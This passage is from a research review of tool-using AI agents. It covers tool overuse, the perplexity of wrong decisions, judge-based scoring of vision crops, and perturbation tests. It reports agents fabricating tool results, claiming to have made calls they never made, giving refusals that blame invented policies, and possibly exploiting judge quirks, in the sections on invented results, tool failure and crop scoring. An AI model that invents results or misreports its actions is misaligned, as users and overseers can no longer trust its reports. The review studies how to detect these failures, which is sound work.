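With a gated bonus, tool use increased in DeepEyes but collapsed in FaithEyes. Differences between the two setups might explain this. DeepEyes only has to supply the coordinates of a rectangle, which leaves less room for error than writing a Python program, as FaithEyes does. DeepEyes also gives its bonus for any crop, whereas the FaithEyes reward shrinks when calls fail or the judge finds them unhelpful, so a careless call gains less. Neither group tested the other's combination of tool and reward, so the cause remains unknown. The results show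 only that gating a bonus on correctness is not enough by itself to keep an agent using its tools.

An accuracy-only reward does not always make an agent stop calling tools. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparison runs, the agent was rewarded only for correct answers and proper format, and it still called its tool on 98.3 percent of attempts at the end of training. They had first fine-tuned it on a thousand examples, then trained it on questions about small details that are hard to see in the full picture. The run lasted only 40 steps, compared with 200 for Hou and colleagues, so the agent may not have had time to drift away from the tool. Another possible reason is that when nearly every attempt in a group includes a call, GRPO has no direct answers to compare them with, so the agent can't discover that it would do as well without the tool.

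### Was the call needed?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether three open vision agents, DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, needed their tools by taking the tools away. Each agent had called its tool on more than 94 percent of questions, but gained very little accuracy from it. On V*, having the tool raised CodeV's accuracy by 3.0 points and PixelReasoner's by 2.6, and slightly lowered DeepEyes's. On HR-Bench 8K, it raised DeepEyes's accuracy by 1.4 points and CodeV's by 1.1, and lowered PixelReasoner's by 1.1.

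These small gains don't show that 97 percent of the calls were useless. A gain of three points could mean that the tool corrected three answers in a hundred and changed nothing else, or that it corrected ten and made seven others wrong. The gain would also be small if the questions required zooming but the agent zoomed in on the wrong place. In that case the agent needs better crops, and training it to make fewer would be a mistake.

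Comparing separately trained agents instead tests whether tools are needed to get a good agent. In the DeepEyes experiments, text-only training raised accuracy on V* by 17.3 points, and training with the cropping tool and gated bonus raised it by 18.9, so nearly all of the improvement was available without cropping. On HR-Bench 8K, text-only training lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while training with the tool raised it by 7.3. Whether cropping is necessary depends heavily on how small the object is in the picture, and an average over benchmarks would hide this.

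To separate unneeded crops from bad ones, one can hand the model the correct crop. Zhao and colleagues build their training method on this idea. They have the current model answer each question several times from the whole picture, and several times from the picture together with a crop that is known to show the object. They keep the question for training only if

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the whole picture ≥ δ

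where δ is a minimum gain that they set in advance. Because they use the model as it stands at that point in training, a question drops out once the model no longer needs help with it. Zheng and colleagues had used a related filter, keeping fine-detail questions that could be solved with the correct region, but they applied it once, before training began.

The second part of the method is a bonus for answering correctly without the tool. The agent gets it only on questions where enough of its attempts are correct and enough succeed without a call. On its own, this bonus can nearly eliminate tool use. When Zhao and colleagues used it without selecting questions, tool use fell below 1 percent of attempts by step 24. When they used the old DeepEyes questions instead of their own, the drop took only 13 steps. With both parts in place, the agent called its tool on 88.8 percent of training attempts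 and scored 77.3 percent on HR-Bench 8K.

Frequent tool calls can help on one set of questions and add little on another. In these comparison runs, the agent that had almost stopped calling its tool scored 71.5 percent on HR-Bench 8K, and the accuracy-only agent that called it on 98.3 percent of attempts scored 71.9. The frequent caller had a larger lead on V*, where it scored 90.1 to the other agent's 86.4, and on ZoomBench, a third benchmark of fine details, where it scored 55.5 to 48.2.

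Unneeded calls also waste money and time, since each returned image adds tokens to the model's context. Wang and colleagues found that CodeV used an average of 31,088 tokens per question on HR-Bench 8K, almost twice as many as DeepEyes and more than twice as many as FaithEyes, though all three scored between 70 and 73 percent.

Such counts differ between studies. Wang and colleagues found that CodeV made an average of 3.1 calls per question on that benchmark, but Hou and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report that at most 1 percent of CodeV's attempts included three or more. The two groups' results for Thyme differ even more. Hou and colleagues report that fewer than 10 percent of its attempts called a visual tool, which would make it a clear case of abandonment, while Wang and colleagues measured about one call per question. Differences in prompts or in the software that runs the tools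 could explain these discrepancies. Claims that an agent overuses or neglects its tools should therefore be limited to the setup in which it was tested.

### Confident mistakes about when to call

A vision agent can always crop its picture, but other agents have to decide whether any of their tools fits the request and whether the user has given enough information to call it. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) divide the choice into four actions: answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or admit that the request can't be met. They train and test on When2Call, a benchmark that labels the right action for each situation. A call counts as needed if the benchmark labels it so, whether or not the particular model could have managed without it.

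Overuse was severe in some of the tested models, which date from 2024 to 2026. The benchmark measures unsupported calls with a "tool hallucination" rate, which was 94.57 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, 59.30 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 10.08 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Larger models did not always have lower rates. Qwen3-235B had a rate of 82.95 percent, compared with 41.47 percent for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

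The researchers then trained that 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with GRPO to choose the right action. Its accuracy rose only from 69.36 to 72.46 percent. Much of the apparent improvement in overuse was a shift toward the opposite mistake. Unsupported calls fell from 41.47 to 5.73 percent, but the rate of false direct answers, where the model answered without calling a tool it needed, rose from 17.11 to 24.76 percent.

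Training also changed how confident the model was when it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues measure uncertainty by perplexity, which they compute from the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the response)

A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and higher values mean more doubt. In the original model, wrong decisions tended to have higher perplexity than right ones, so a developer could have used perplexity as a warning sign of mistakes. After training, the share of wrong decisions made with low uncertainty rose from 34.50 to 70.21 percent. These can't be percentages of all decisions, because the trained model was wrong less than 28 percent of the time. If they are percentages of wrong decisions, confident mistakes rose from about 11 to about 19 percent of all decisions, even though mistakes overall became slightly rarer.

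Some of this rise may have little to do with tools. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the responses it rewards, which lowers perplexity in general, so more responses of every kind fall below a fixed cut-off. Whatever the cause, a system that asks a person to check the agent's uncertain decisions would miss most of the wrong ones. However, the finding comes from one small model, and larger ones might behave differently.

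Their remedy, TRUST, multiplies the reward for choosing the right action by a coefficient between 0 and 1. The coefficient is larger when the model's wrong responses to a question have higher perplexity than its right ones. Before this multiplication, the right action earns 3 points, while confusing a direct answer with a tool call earns 2 and most other mistakes earn 1. If the wrong responses' perplexity is higher by 0.1, the coefficient is 0.73 and the right action earns about 2.2 points, but if it is lower by 0.1, the coefficient is 0.27 and the right action earns about 0.8.

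TRUST raised accuracy to 80.83 percent and cut false direct answers to 5.07 percent, although unsupported calls, at 17.83 percent, were more common than after plain GRPO. These results are better than the formula would suggest. All responses to one question share the same coefficient, so the gap between right and wrong actions is narrowest on questions where the model is confidently wrong, which is where it most needs correcting.

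Zhou and colleagues found a further problem with training on isolated decisions when they tested the models on BFCL-V4, a broader benchmark of tool use. Plain GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on one set of function-calling tasks from 71.06 to 86.33 percent, but lowered its score on multi-turn conversations from 52.00 to 22.75 percent. With TRUST, the multi-turn score was 49.62 percent, so most of the damage came from how the decisions were rewarded rather than from training on single decisions.

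## Invented tool calls and invented results

Agents sometimes describe calls they never made, call tools that don't exist, or state values that no tool returned. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent handling a travel booking clicked through a website without taking the snapshot it needed to see the page. It wrote "I can see the reservation details page" anyway, then created two events in a real Google Calendar with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status. Another agent wrote an email that mentioned an attached handbook, but its tool call contained no attachment.

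Thyme's tendency to reason about crops it had never made is a similar failure, and it helps explain the agent's very low scores for on-target crops. Hou and colleagues noticed this while inspecting attempts by hand, but they do not report how many attempts mention an imaginary crop.

Calling a tool that doesn't exist isn't dishonest in itself. The software normally returns an error, which the agent can report to the user. The agent's report becomes false when it also makes up the tool's output.

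### Checking claims against the log

The software that runs an agent's calls can log each one with its arguments and output. Researchers then don't need a judge model to check whether a claimed call has a matching log entry, or whether the tool it names is on the list of tools the agent had.

Values are harder to check because agents legitimately round, convert and add up what their tools return. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, built a checker for simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. It uses pattern matching to extract temperatures, dates, prices and similar values from the answer, and accepts a value only if it appears in the correct tool output or the user's question, or can be derived from them by a simple step such as taking an average. Outputs from calls about the wrong city or patient don't count, so an agent can't pass by copying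 a real number from the wrong record. This requires knowing in advance which calls are correct, which is feasible for simulated tasks but rarely for a real user's request.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, check for fabrication without needing to know the right answer. A program extracts the main values from the agent's final answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output. For sums, averages and counts, it first recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved, so that it doesn't reject a correct total as invented. In an earlier version, a language model decided whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

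People who judge only the answer can also miss invented results. In Gurram's study, three annotators compared agents' answers with short descriptions of the tasks, and their majority verdict disagreed with the checker in 18 cases. In eight of these, the agent had run no tool but had described a plausible result. The correct tool outputs supported the checker in 16 of the 18 cases and the annotators in none. A crude text-matching score did even worse. It gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rarely ran its tools, 63.4 percent on 306 attempts, while the checker gave it 5.6 percent. Training an agent on the text-matching score would therefore reward it for inventing results.

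Log checks can also let bad answers through. The program that Kaynar and colleagues use rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the outputs, so an answer with one real value can pass even if the others are invented. *PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes a set of tools for genome-writing agents, uses a stricter audit in which every number must match a tool result. But an agent that called no tools still passed, because its prose answer contained no numbers.

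The hardest cases involve real numbers and a false claim about them. In one run, an agent reported 32,000 as the total revenue across all rows of a file, but the tool had returned only half the rows, and the correct total was 48,750. Recalculating from the returned rows also gives 32,000, so the error is in claiming that the total covers the whole file. Someone could catch this from the log only if it also recorded how many rows the file had.

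A log can't show what an agent did between calls, either. If an agent writes that it compared two pages and found the first more convincing, the log can show only that it opened both. It takes an experiment to test whether the agent's answer relied on the comparison.

The software that runs an agent can also cause false reports. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without running any call in 0 to 42.5 percent of attempts, depending on which of 13 models they used. These are lower bounds, because the detection rules miss some phrasings. Much of the problem came from the software, which looked first for the words "Final Answer:" and didn't interrupt a model after it had written a call. If a model wrote a call and a final answer together, the software ended the attempt without running the call. The model still made up the result, but it might have reported a real one if the software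 had paused to run the tool.

Something like this could explain the conflicting counts of Thyme's calls. That is only a guess, but one could test it by running Thyme in Hou and colleagues' software and in Wang and colleagues' software, and comparing the text it writes with the calls that run in each.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model does after a valid call returns nothing usable. Each of its 1,024 questions asks for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The model can't answer from memory, so it must call the tool. Every call returns the same useless output, so retrying doesn't help, and the model should report that the lookup failed.

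They ran most of the experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and used the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The judge sorts responses into four groups:

- an honest report that the tool failed
- an unfaithful refusal, which blames an invented policy or limitation, such as "I am not able to access account balances"
- a hedged answer, which gives a value with a warning
- a fabrication, which gives a value without a warning

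The dishonest rate counts fabrications and unfaithful refusals. On 336 questions, the tool's description didn't cover the requested value, so a refusal that said so would have been true. Sethi and colleagues left these questions out of the main analysis, which kept 688.

With a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the value returned by the tool, 14.10 percent of responses were dishonest. All but about one of these were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the kind of failure:

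| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Status "error": server error | 0.0 |
| Status "error": timeout | 0.0 |
| Status "ok": output cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| Status "ok": empty result | 8.1 |
| Status "ok": requested field missing | 14.0 |
| Status "ok": outdated or unavailable value | 18.6 |
| Status "ok": garbled value | 23.3 |
| Status "ok": "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3 |

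The overall figure of 14.10 percent is an average over eight equally common types of failure. Without the two types in which the tool reported an error, the average would be 18.8 percent. A deployed agent's fabrication rate therefore depends on how its tools tend to fail, which these simulated tools can't show.

The label "fabrication" also covers both inventing a value and repeating an unusable one. If the tool returns "#Zx!!" as the balance, the model may invent a balance of $4,182.30, or it may write "The current balance is #Zx!!" The second response is useless, but a search of the log would find that string. About 61 percent of the dishonest responses involve redacted or garbled values, where the model had something to repeat. The reported rates don't separate repetition from invention, so the share of responses with an invented value could be well below 14 percent.

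The system prompt also affected the dishonest rate, which was 10.17 percent with a neutral prompt and 24.67 percent with the one that ships with CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. Sethi and colleagues note that CrewAI's prompt contained the firmest demand for a final answer. They examined the prompts of nine frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do if a tool failed.

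The proposed fix makes the model write a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED before it answers. This cut the rate of dishonest responses from 14.10 to 0.87 percent; 92 responses improved and one got worse. However, the tool failed on every question, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. The test can't show whether the line also makes a model reject good results. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports a similar benefit from making models report their evidence in a structured form, but it also tests only blocked tasks.

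The labels warrant some caution because the judge comes from the same family as the main model and only one person checked its verdicts, on a sample of 30 responses. Three other models, including the open gpt-oss-120b, also fabricated 6 to 17 percentage points more often when instructed to rely on tool output.

Agents are less honest about announced errors in longer tasks. Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made a particular tool call fail. In 17.3 percent of 2,100 runs, the agent ended by stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. It was highest, at 38.3 percent, when the data was truncated or otherwise degraded. It was 15.3 percent when the operating system denied access to a file and 14.7 percent after a timeout, whereas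 Sethi and colleagues found no such answers after announced errors.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the account-balance test, an agent has no other way to find the answer. These longer tasks offer a second way, and an agent that tries it after an error can make new mistakes. The grading is also broader, since it counts any wrong answer stated as fact, including an accurate sum of half the rows. Some of these agents reported what their tools had returned but didn't notice that data was missing.

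Kaynar and colleagues reduced the rate from 17.3 to 10.8 percent by adding a monitor that combines the log checks with advice from a second model. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. The second model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents, so its advice may account for part of the gain.

### Training to reason, and missing tools

These failure tests compare finished models, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning makes agents invent things. The question came up in 2025, when reports on OpenAI's o3, including the research group Transluce's investigation of a pre-release version, suggested that stronger reasoning might come with more hallucination. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Reasoning Trap* by training a model themselves.

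The benchmark covers 296 tools, with two questions for each. In the first test, the user asks for a tool by name but the agent has no tools. In the second, the agent has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sometimes acted as if it had the right tool. When the user asked it to look up a restaurant with a tool it didn't have, it claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

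Yin and colleagues trained this model twice with GRPO on synthetic tasks that require tools. The two runs used the same data and reward, and differed only in whether the model had to write out its reasoning before acting. They then tried two remedies on the version that reasoned. The table gives hallucination rates in percent and the reward on held-out tool tasks.

| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
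|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus an instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Both versions started from the same model, so this is good evidence that training with reasoning caused the large increase in this model. It's less clear that the reasoning itself was responsible, because the version that reasoned also learned the task much better, raising its reward by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other. Perhaps any agent that learns to use tools that well becomes too likely to use them. Comparing the two versions at points in training where they earned the same reward would help separate these explanations.

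The judge also defined hallucination broadly, counting any direct answer to the question and any use of the irrelevant tool, even though that tool existed. The 100 percent hallucination rate in the second test therefore doesn't mean the agent invented a tool every time. The prompt for that test also told the agent that it needed to call functions, which encourages a model that follows instructions to call one when it shouldn't.

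Training on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that involve no tools, also raised both rates, so a habit of calling tools can't be the whole explanation. In both kinds of training, every problem has an answer, so the agent never earns a reward for admitting that it can't help. Reinforcement learning can also reduce invented tool use if the reward covers cases in which the agent should decline. Zhou and colleagues used such a reward with GRPO, and unsupported calls fell sharply, though on a different model and benchmark.

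Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. After the mathematics training, its internal representations of tool questions had changed more than those of mathematics questions. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the tool questions fell below 0.75 in some layers, while the mathematics questions stayed above 0.9. But after training on tool tasks, the representations of both kinds of question had changed by about the same amount, so this change accompanies the hallucinations but doesn't explain them.

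Of the two remedies tested, telling the agent not to use tools it hadn't been given barely helped. The other, preference training, used pairs of responses to teach the model to favor an honest admission when the tool was missing and a correct call when it was available. This lowered both rates a lot, but the model lost nearly half of the reward gained from reinforcement learning and still hallucinated more than it had before any training. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes agents less useful. Two remedies tested on one 7-billion-parameter model are too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the researchers didn't try rewarding honest refusals during the reinforcement learning itself.

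Larger models show smaller differences in the same direction. With no tool available, the rate was 1.0 percent for the standard version of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and 4.4 percent for its reasoning version. Such pairs differ in more than one part of their training, so Qwen3 models, whose reasoning users can switch on and off, allow a cleaner comparison. Switching reasoning on raised the no-tool rate from 4.1 to 5.4 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model, a difference of about four responses, and from 5.1 to 8.8 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2 to 56.8 percent in the smaller model and from 46.6 to 50.7 percent in the larger one.

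Reasoning can also prevent fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4, which they describe as a reasoning model, fabricated least of the four. The two results are compatible because an agent without the right tool has to decline to act, while an agent with truncated data has to notice that something is missing. Writing out its reasoning gives the agent another chance to notice. A test like that of Kaynar and colleagues would have to be run on the same model before and after reinforcement learning to show whether the training makes agents worse at noticing missing data.

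## Whether tool outputs contain the needed evidence

A log can show that an agent cropped a picture, but not whether the crop contains the object the question asks about. Checking that requires looking at the crop, and a benchmark run produces too many crops for a few researchers to inspect, so they mostly use a judge model. Their claims that vision agents often crop the wrong place therefore rest largely on judge models' assessments.

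### CodeV's protocol

Hou and colleagues collect every crop from an attempt and send each one to GPT-4o with the question. They prompt GPT-4o to output 1 if the crop clearly shows any object or content that the question mentions or implies, and 0 otherwise. An attempt counts as faithful if at least one of its crops gets a 1. They don't give GPT-4o the original picture or the agent's reasoning or answer. The score therefore measures the relevance of the crops, and an attempt can count as faithful even if the agent ignores the relevant crop.

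Among correct answers on V*, 57 percent of DeepEyes's and 43 percent of PixelReasoner's came with a crop that passed. Hou and colleagues also report the attempts that were both correct and faithful as a percentage of all test questions, including those the agent got wrong, which gives lower figures. PixelReasoner scores 34.1 percent on V* by this measure, and its accuracy there is 79.6 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 43 percent, which matches the earlier result. For DeepEyes, the same calculation gives 59 percent instead of the published 57, a small discrepancy that Hou and colleagues don't explain.

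The table gives the published percentages of all questions, followed by the percentages of correct answers that they imply.

| Agent | V*, all | V*, correct | HR-Bench 4K, all | HR-Bench 4K, correct | HR-Bench 8K, all | HR-Bench 8K, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 49.7 | 59 | 24.7 | 34 | 6.7 | 10 |
| PixelReasoner | 34.1 | 43 | 20.1 | 29 | 7.6 | 11 |
| Thyme | 7.0 | 8 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
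| CodeV | 68.0 | 80 | 33.5 | 44 | 13.3 | 19 |

Dividing by all questions mixes relevance with accuracy, because an agent that always crops the right place but answers only 70 percent of questions correctly can't score above 70 percent. Dividing by correct answers avoids this, but it scores each agent only on the questions it got right, and those differ between agents.

Neither version distinguishes cropping the wrong place from not cropping at all. Hou and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of Thyme's attempts called a visual tool. On V*, 7.0 percent of all attempts were correct and had an on-target crop. If Thyme also called a tool in fewer than 10 percent of its attempts there, at least 70 percent of the attempts with a tool call met both conditions, and its very low score would mostly reflect how rarely it crops. Its score of 1.2 percent on HR-Bench 8K is too low to support the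 same conclusion.

All the agents do much worse on HR-Bench 8K. Even CodeV has an on-target crop for fewer than one in five of its correct answers. Hou and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to find a small region in a very large picture. That is plausible, and the agents can evidently answer many of these questions without a good crop, since removing the tool barely changes their accuracy. The judge may also be making more mistakes, because its prompt requires an object to be clearly visible, and a very small object can look blurred even in a well-placed crop.

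### FaithEyes and the images it throws away

Wang and colleagues changed most parts of this protocol when they evaluated FaithEyes. They considered only correct answers for which the agent produced at least one image, so an agent wasn't penalized for answering directly. They gave the judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, the original picture alongside the crop. They prompted it to find the target in the original, then check that the crop contained the target and was reasonably focused on it. Under these criteria, a crop could pass even if it was blurred, but not if it was nearly a copy of the full picture.

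FaithEyes complicates the scoring because, unusually, a second copy of the model checks whether each image the agent produces helps with the question. In normal use, the system discards unhelpful images and gives the agent only the verdict and a short explanation. If it discards the only image in an attempt, the attempt drops out of the score because it no longer contains an image.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions correctly and makes one crop for each, of which 70 are on target. Its score is 70 percent. If the filter discards 25 of the 30 bad crops and two of the good ones, 68 of the remaining 73 are on target, and the score rises to 93 percent even though the agent hasn't become any better at cropping.

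Wang and colleagues therefore also report scores with every image kept. The table shows these scores for two versions of FaithEyes, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. For the Qwen3-VL-8B version, it also shows the score after discarding images.

| Version | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all images kept | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 |
| 8B, all images kept | 91.6 | 81.6 | 70.8 |
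| 8B, unhelpful images discarded | 96.1 | 94.6 | 91.2 |

Discarding images adds 4.5 points on V* and 20.4 on HR-Bench 8K. If each attempt had one crop and the filter never discarded a good one, it would have to remove about three-quarters of the bad crops to produce the larger increase. This filtering helps because it leaves the agent with fewer irrelevant images to reason from. But the scores with all images kept better reflect how well the agent crops, and they are fairer to compare with those of agents that have no filter. A filter could also raise the score after discarding by keeping only the most obvious crops. Nearly all of these would be on target, but the agent would have lost many useful ones.

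With all images kept, the 7B version of FaithEyes still beats CodeV, the best of the earlier agents in this test, by 1.6 to 41 points depending on the benchmark. This comparison is fair in that both agents faced the same judge and rules. CodeV's 19 percent on HR-Bench 8K and FaithEyes's 53 percent come from different papers with different protocols, so the 34-point gap between them is not a reliable measure of how much better FaithEyes is. The later protocol leaves out attempts without images and accepts blurred crops, which both tend to raise scores, but it also requires the crop to focus on the target, which tends to lower them. Determining the net effect would require scoring the same saved attempts under both protocols.

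### What passes as a relevant crop

Hou and colleagues print one attempt in which the agent must say whether a mailbox is to the left or right of a woman. According to the agent, its first crop shows only her face and part of a wall. The crop is relevant because the question mentions the woman, so it should pass their test. But nobody could tell from it which side of her the mailbox is on.

The agent notices that the mailbox is missing and makes a larger crop that contains both. Hou and colleagues present this attempt as an example of unfaithful tool use, although either crop would make it faithful under their stated rule. The same is true of their other unfaithful example, in which the agent has to say where a person is standing relative to a recycling bin. The first crop shows the person, and the second shows both. Hou and colleagues don't explain the labels.

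A stricter test could require every object in the question to appear in some crop, but it would still be imperfect for questions about position. A tight crop of the woman and another of the mailbox would satisfy the rule, but neither image shows how the two are arranged. The agent could work that out from the coordinates of its crops or look at the full picture, which is often the best evidence. A low relevance score on questions about position may therefore be weak evidence that an agent sees poorly.

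The second crop in the recycling-bin example shows another weakness. It measures 7,000 by 4,000 pixels, which covers 73 percent of the 7,680 by 4,992 original. A crop this large will contain most things anyone could ask about. GPT-4o may reject it if the objects are too small to see clearly, but its prompt doesn't mention crop size. Wang and colleagues' rule against near-copies addresses the problem more directly, although the judge still has to decide what counts as a near-copy.

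GPT-4o also can't tell whether a crop shows the right instance of an object. If a street scene contains five women and the question is about the one beside the mailbox, a crop of any of them shows "a woman". Giving the judge the original picture helps if the judge can find the target in it, but on very large pictures this is also hard for the agents.

### More crops, more chances

An attempt passes if any of its crops passes, so an agent that crops more often has more chances to pass. If each crop independently has a 40 percent chance of passing, an agent that crops once passes 40 percent of the time, and one that crops three times passes 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³).

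CodeV's extra tool calls could account for much of its lead over DeepEyes on the HR-Bench tests in the share of correct answers that have an on-target crop. Wang and colleagues count about one call per question for DeepEyes, while Hou and colleagues report that CodeV's attempts on these benchmarks shift toward two. On HR-Bench 8K, 9.7 percent of DeepEyes's correct answers have an on-target crop. A second, independent try would raise that to 1 − 0.903², or 18.5 percent, almost the same as CodeV's 18.7 percent. On HR-Bench 4K, two tries would give DeepEyes 56 percent, well above CodeV's 44 percent.

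These figures overestimate DeepEyes, because an agent that misses a hard target once will probably miss it again, so its tries aren't independent, and because CodeV doesn't always crop twice. But they show that the HR-Bench scores are weak evidence that CodeV aims each crop better. The V* scores are stronger evidence, because CodeV usually makes only one call there (1.3 on average, according to Wang and colleagues). If DeepEyes made a second try on 30 percent of questions, its score would rise from 59 to about 66 percent, still well short of CodeV's 80.

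Whether the extra chances are a flaw depends on what one wants to know. An agent that sees its first crop missed and tries again is doing what its developers want, and the rule rightly gives it credit if the second crop contains the target. However, the rule gives the same credit to an agent that crops at random until one crop contains the target. Reporting the share of individual crops that pass, alongside the share of attempts, would help distinguish the two.

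### Training on nearly the same test

CodeV's training included a reward for relevant crops, awarded by a Qwen2.5-VL-32B judge. The judge gave full marks to an image that clearly contained at least one object mentioned in the question, and the evaluation prompt for GPT-4o uses almost exactly the same criterion. A high score therefore shows that CodeV's training worked as designed, and DeepEyes and PixelReasoner were never trained to meet this criterion. The score is weaker evidence of anything broader, since a crop of the woman without the mailbox would earn full marks in training and pass the evaluation. Evaluating with a different model helps because CodeV may have learned to exploit mistakes peculiar to the Qwen judge, but it doesn't help with mistakes that both judges make or with weaknesses in the criterion itself.

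Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach. They wrote a new prompt for the evaluation but used the same judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, that wrote the explanations FaithEyes was trained on. When they also replaced the agent's own filter with this model, the scores with all images kept rose by 1.6 points on V*, 2.4 on HR-Bench 4K and 3.1 on HR-Bench 8K. They take the increase as a sign of how much a stronger judge could improve the agent's tool use. But because Qwen3-VL-235B was then both the filter and the judge, some of the increase may only reflect the consistency of its own judgments. Average accuracy on the three benchmarks rose only from 79.4 to 79.7 percent.

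### Checking crops against boxes

A judge isn't needed if someone has already marked where the target is. V* comes with boxes around the relevant objects, so a program can compare each crop with the box. Hou and colleagues considered rewarding overlap between crops and boxes during training but decided against it because few datasets have boxes. That is a good reason not to train on them, but researchers can still use the V* boxes to check a judge.

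The choice of overlap measure makes a large difference. Intersection over union, a common measure, divides the area that two rectangles share by the total area they cover together. Coverage is the share of the target box that falls inside the crop. Suppose the slippers occupy a 50 by 40 pixel box in the earlier boat picture, which is 2,251 by 1,500 pixels.

| Crop | Coverage | Intersection over union |
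|---|---|---|
| 200 × 100 pixels, containing the whole box | 100% | 10% |
| 50 × 40 pixels, shifted sideways by half its width | 50% | 33% |
| The full picture | 100% | 0.06% |

Intersection over union scores the crop that cuts the slippers in half higher than the one that shows them with some surroundings, even though the second is more useful. Coverage ranks these two crops correctly but gives the whole picture a perfect score. A sensible box test would therefore require high coverage and limit the size of the crop.

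Zhao and colleagues sorted agents' first crops on V* by coverage. A crop counts as showing the target if it covers at least 90 percent of a target box, and as missing it if it covers less than 10 percent. They excluded crops in between. They were testing whether agents describe their crops correctly, so they don't report how many crops were on target, but the error rates imply shares of about 72 percent for DeepEyes, 52 percent for PixelReasoner and 79 percent for CodeV.

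The models rank in the same order as in Hou and colleagues' results, which is some evidence that GPT-4o's verdicts reflect real differences. But CodeV's lead over DeepEyes is only about 7 points, compared with 21 among correct answers in the earlier test. Differences between the tests could explain the smaller gap. The box test covers only first crops, which removes any advantage from cropping repeatedly, and it includes attempts with wrong answers. It also leaves out partial crops, which raises the percentages. If a fifth of DeepEyes's first crops were partial and GPT-4o would have rejected all of them, 72 percent of the remaining crops would be 58 percent of the total, close to GPT-4o's figure. GPT-4o may also reject some crops that do contain the target. Applying both tests to the same crops would show why the results differ.

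### Do the judges agree with people?

Neither Hou and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report comparing their judge's verdicts with human labels. The nearest evidence comes from a related task.

Uppaal and colleagues found that their best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation of only 0.69 with human annotators on whether written descriptions were true to a picture. Its correlation fell to 0.65 with a more elaborate prompt that involved rationales. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.66, and the weakest judge, LLaVA-NeXT, scored 0.45. The researchers describe anything above 0.6 as acceptable. They did not test GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL-235B, and their judges assessed sentences, not crops. Deciding whether a crop contains a mailbox ought to be easier than checking every detail of a description, unless the mailbox is only a few pixels wide.

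Some simple arithmetic shows why the missing checks matter. Let t be the true share of crops that are on target, s the share of on-target crops that the judge accepts, and f the share of off-target crops that it accepts by mistake. The measured share is then

m = s · t + f · (1 − t)

Suppose 60 percent of an agent's crops are on target, and the judge accepts 90 percent of good crops and 5 percent of bad ones. The measured share is 56 percent, close to the true share. Now suppose the agent crops equally well on larger photographs, but the targets are so small that the judge accepts only half of the good crops and still 5 percent of the bad ones. The measured share falls to 32 percent, and the agent appears much worse at cropping. This effect could explain some of the drop between V* and HR-Bench 8K.

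Comparisons between agents on one benchmark are safer. With the first judge, true shares of 80 and 60 percent would be measured as 73 and 56, so the gap shrinks slightly but the order stays the same. This assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes for every agent. Its mistakes might differ if, for instance, one agent enlarges its crops more than another, making small objects easier to recognize.

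A few hundred hand-labeled crops from each agent and benchmark would be enough to estimate s and f. Solving the equation for t then gives the corrected share, (m − f)/(s − f). For the judge that recognizes only half of the small targets, this recovers the true share of 60 percent from the measured 32 percent.

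## Whether answers depend on tool outputs

A crop can show the right object and still have no influence on the answer. To check whether an agent uses its tool outputs, researchers run a perturbation test, in which they corrupt, replace or remove the outputs and record whether the agent's reasoning, next action or answer changes. In the slippers example, they might return a gray rectangle instead of the enlarged crop. If the agent still answers "blue", it did not need the crop for that answer.

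### Perturbing CodeV's crops

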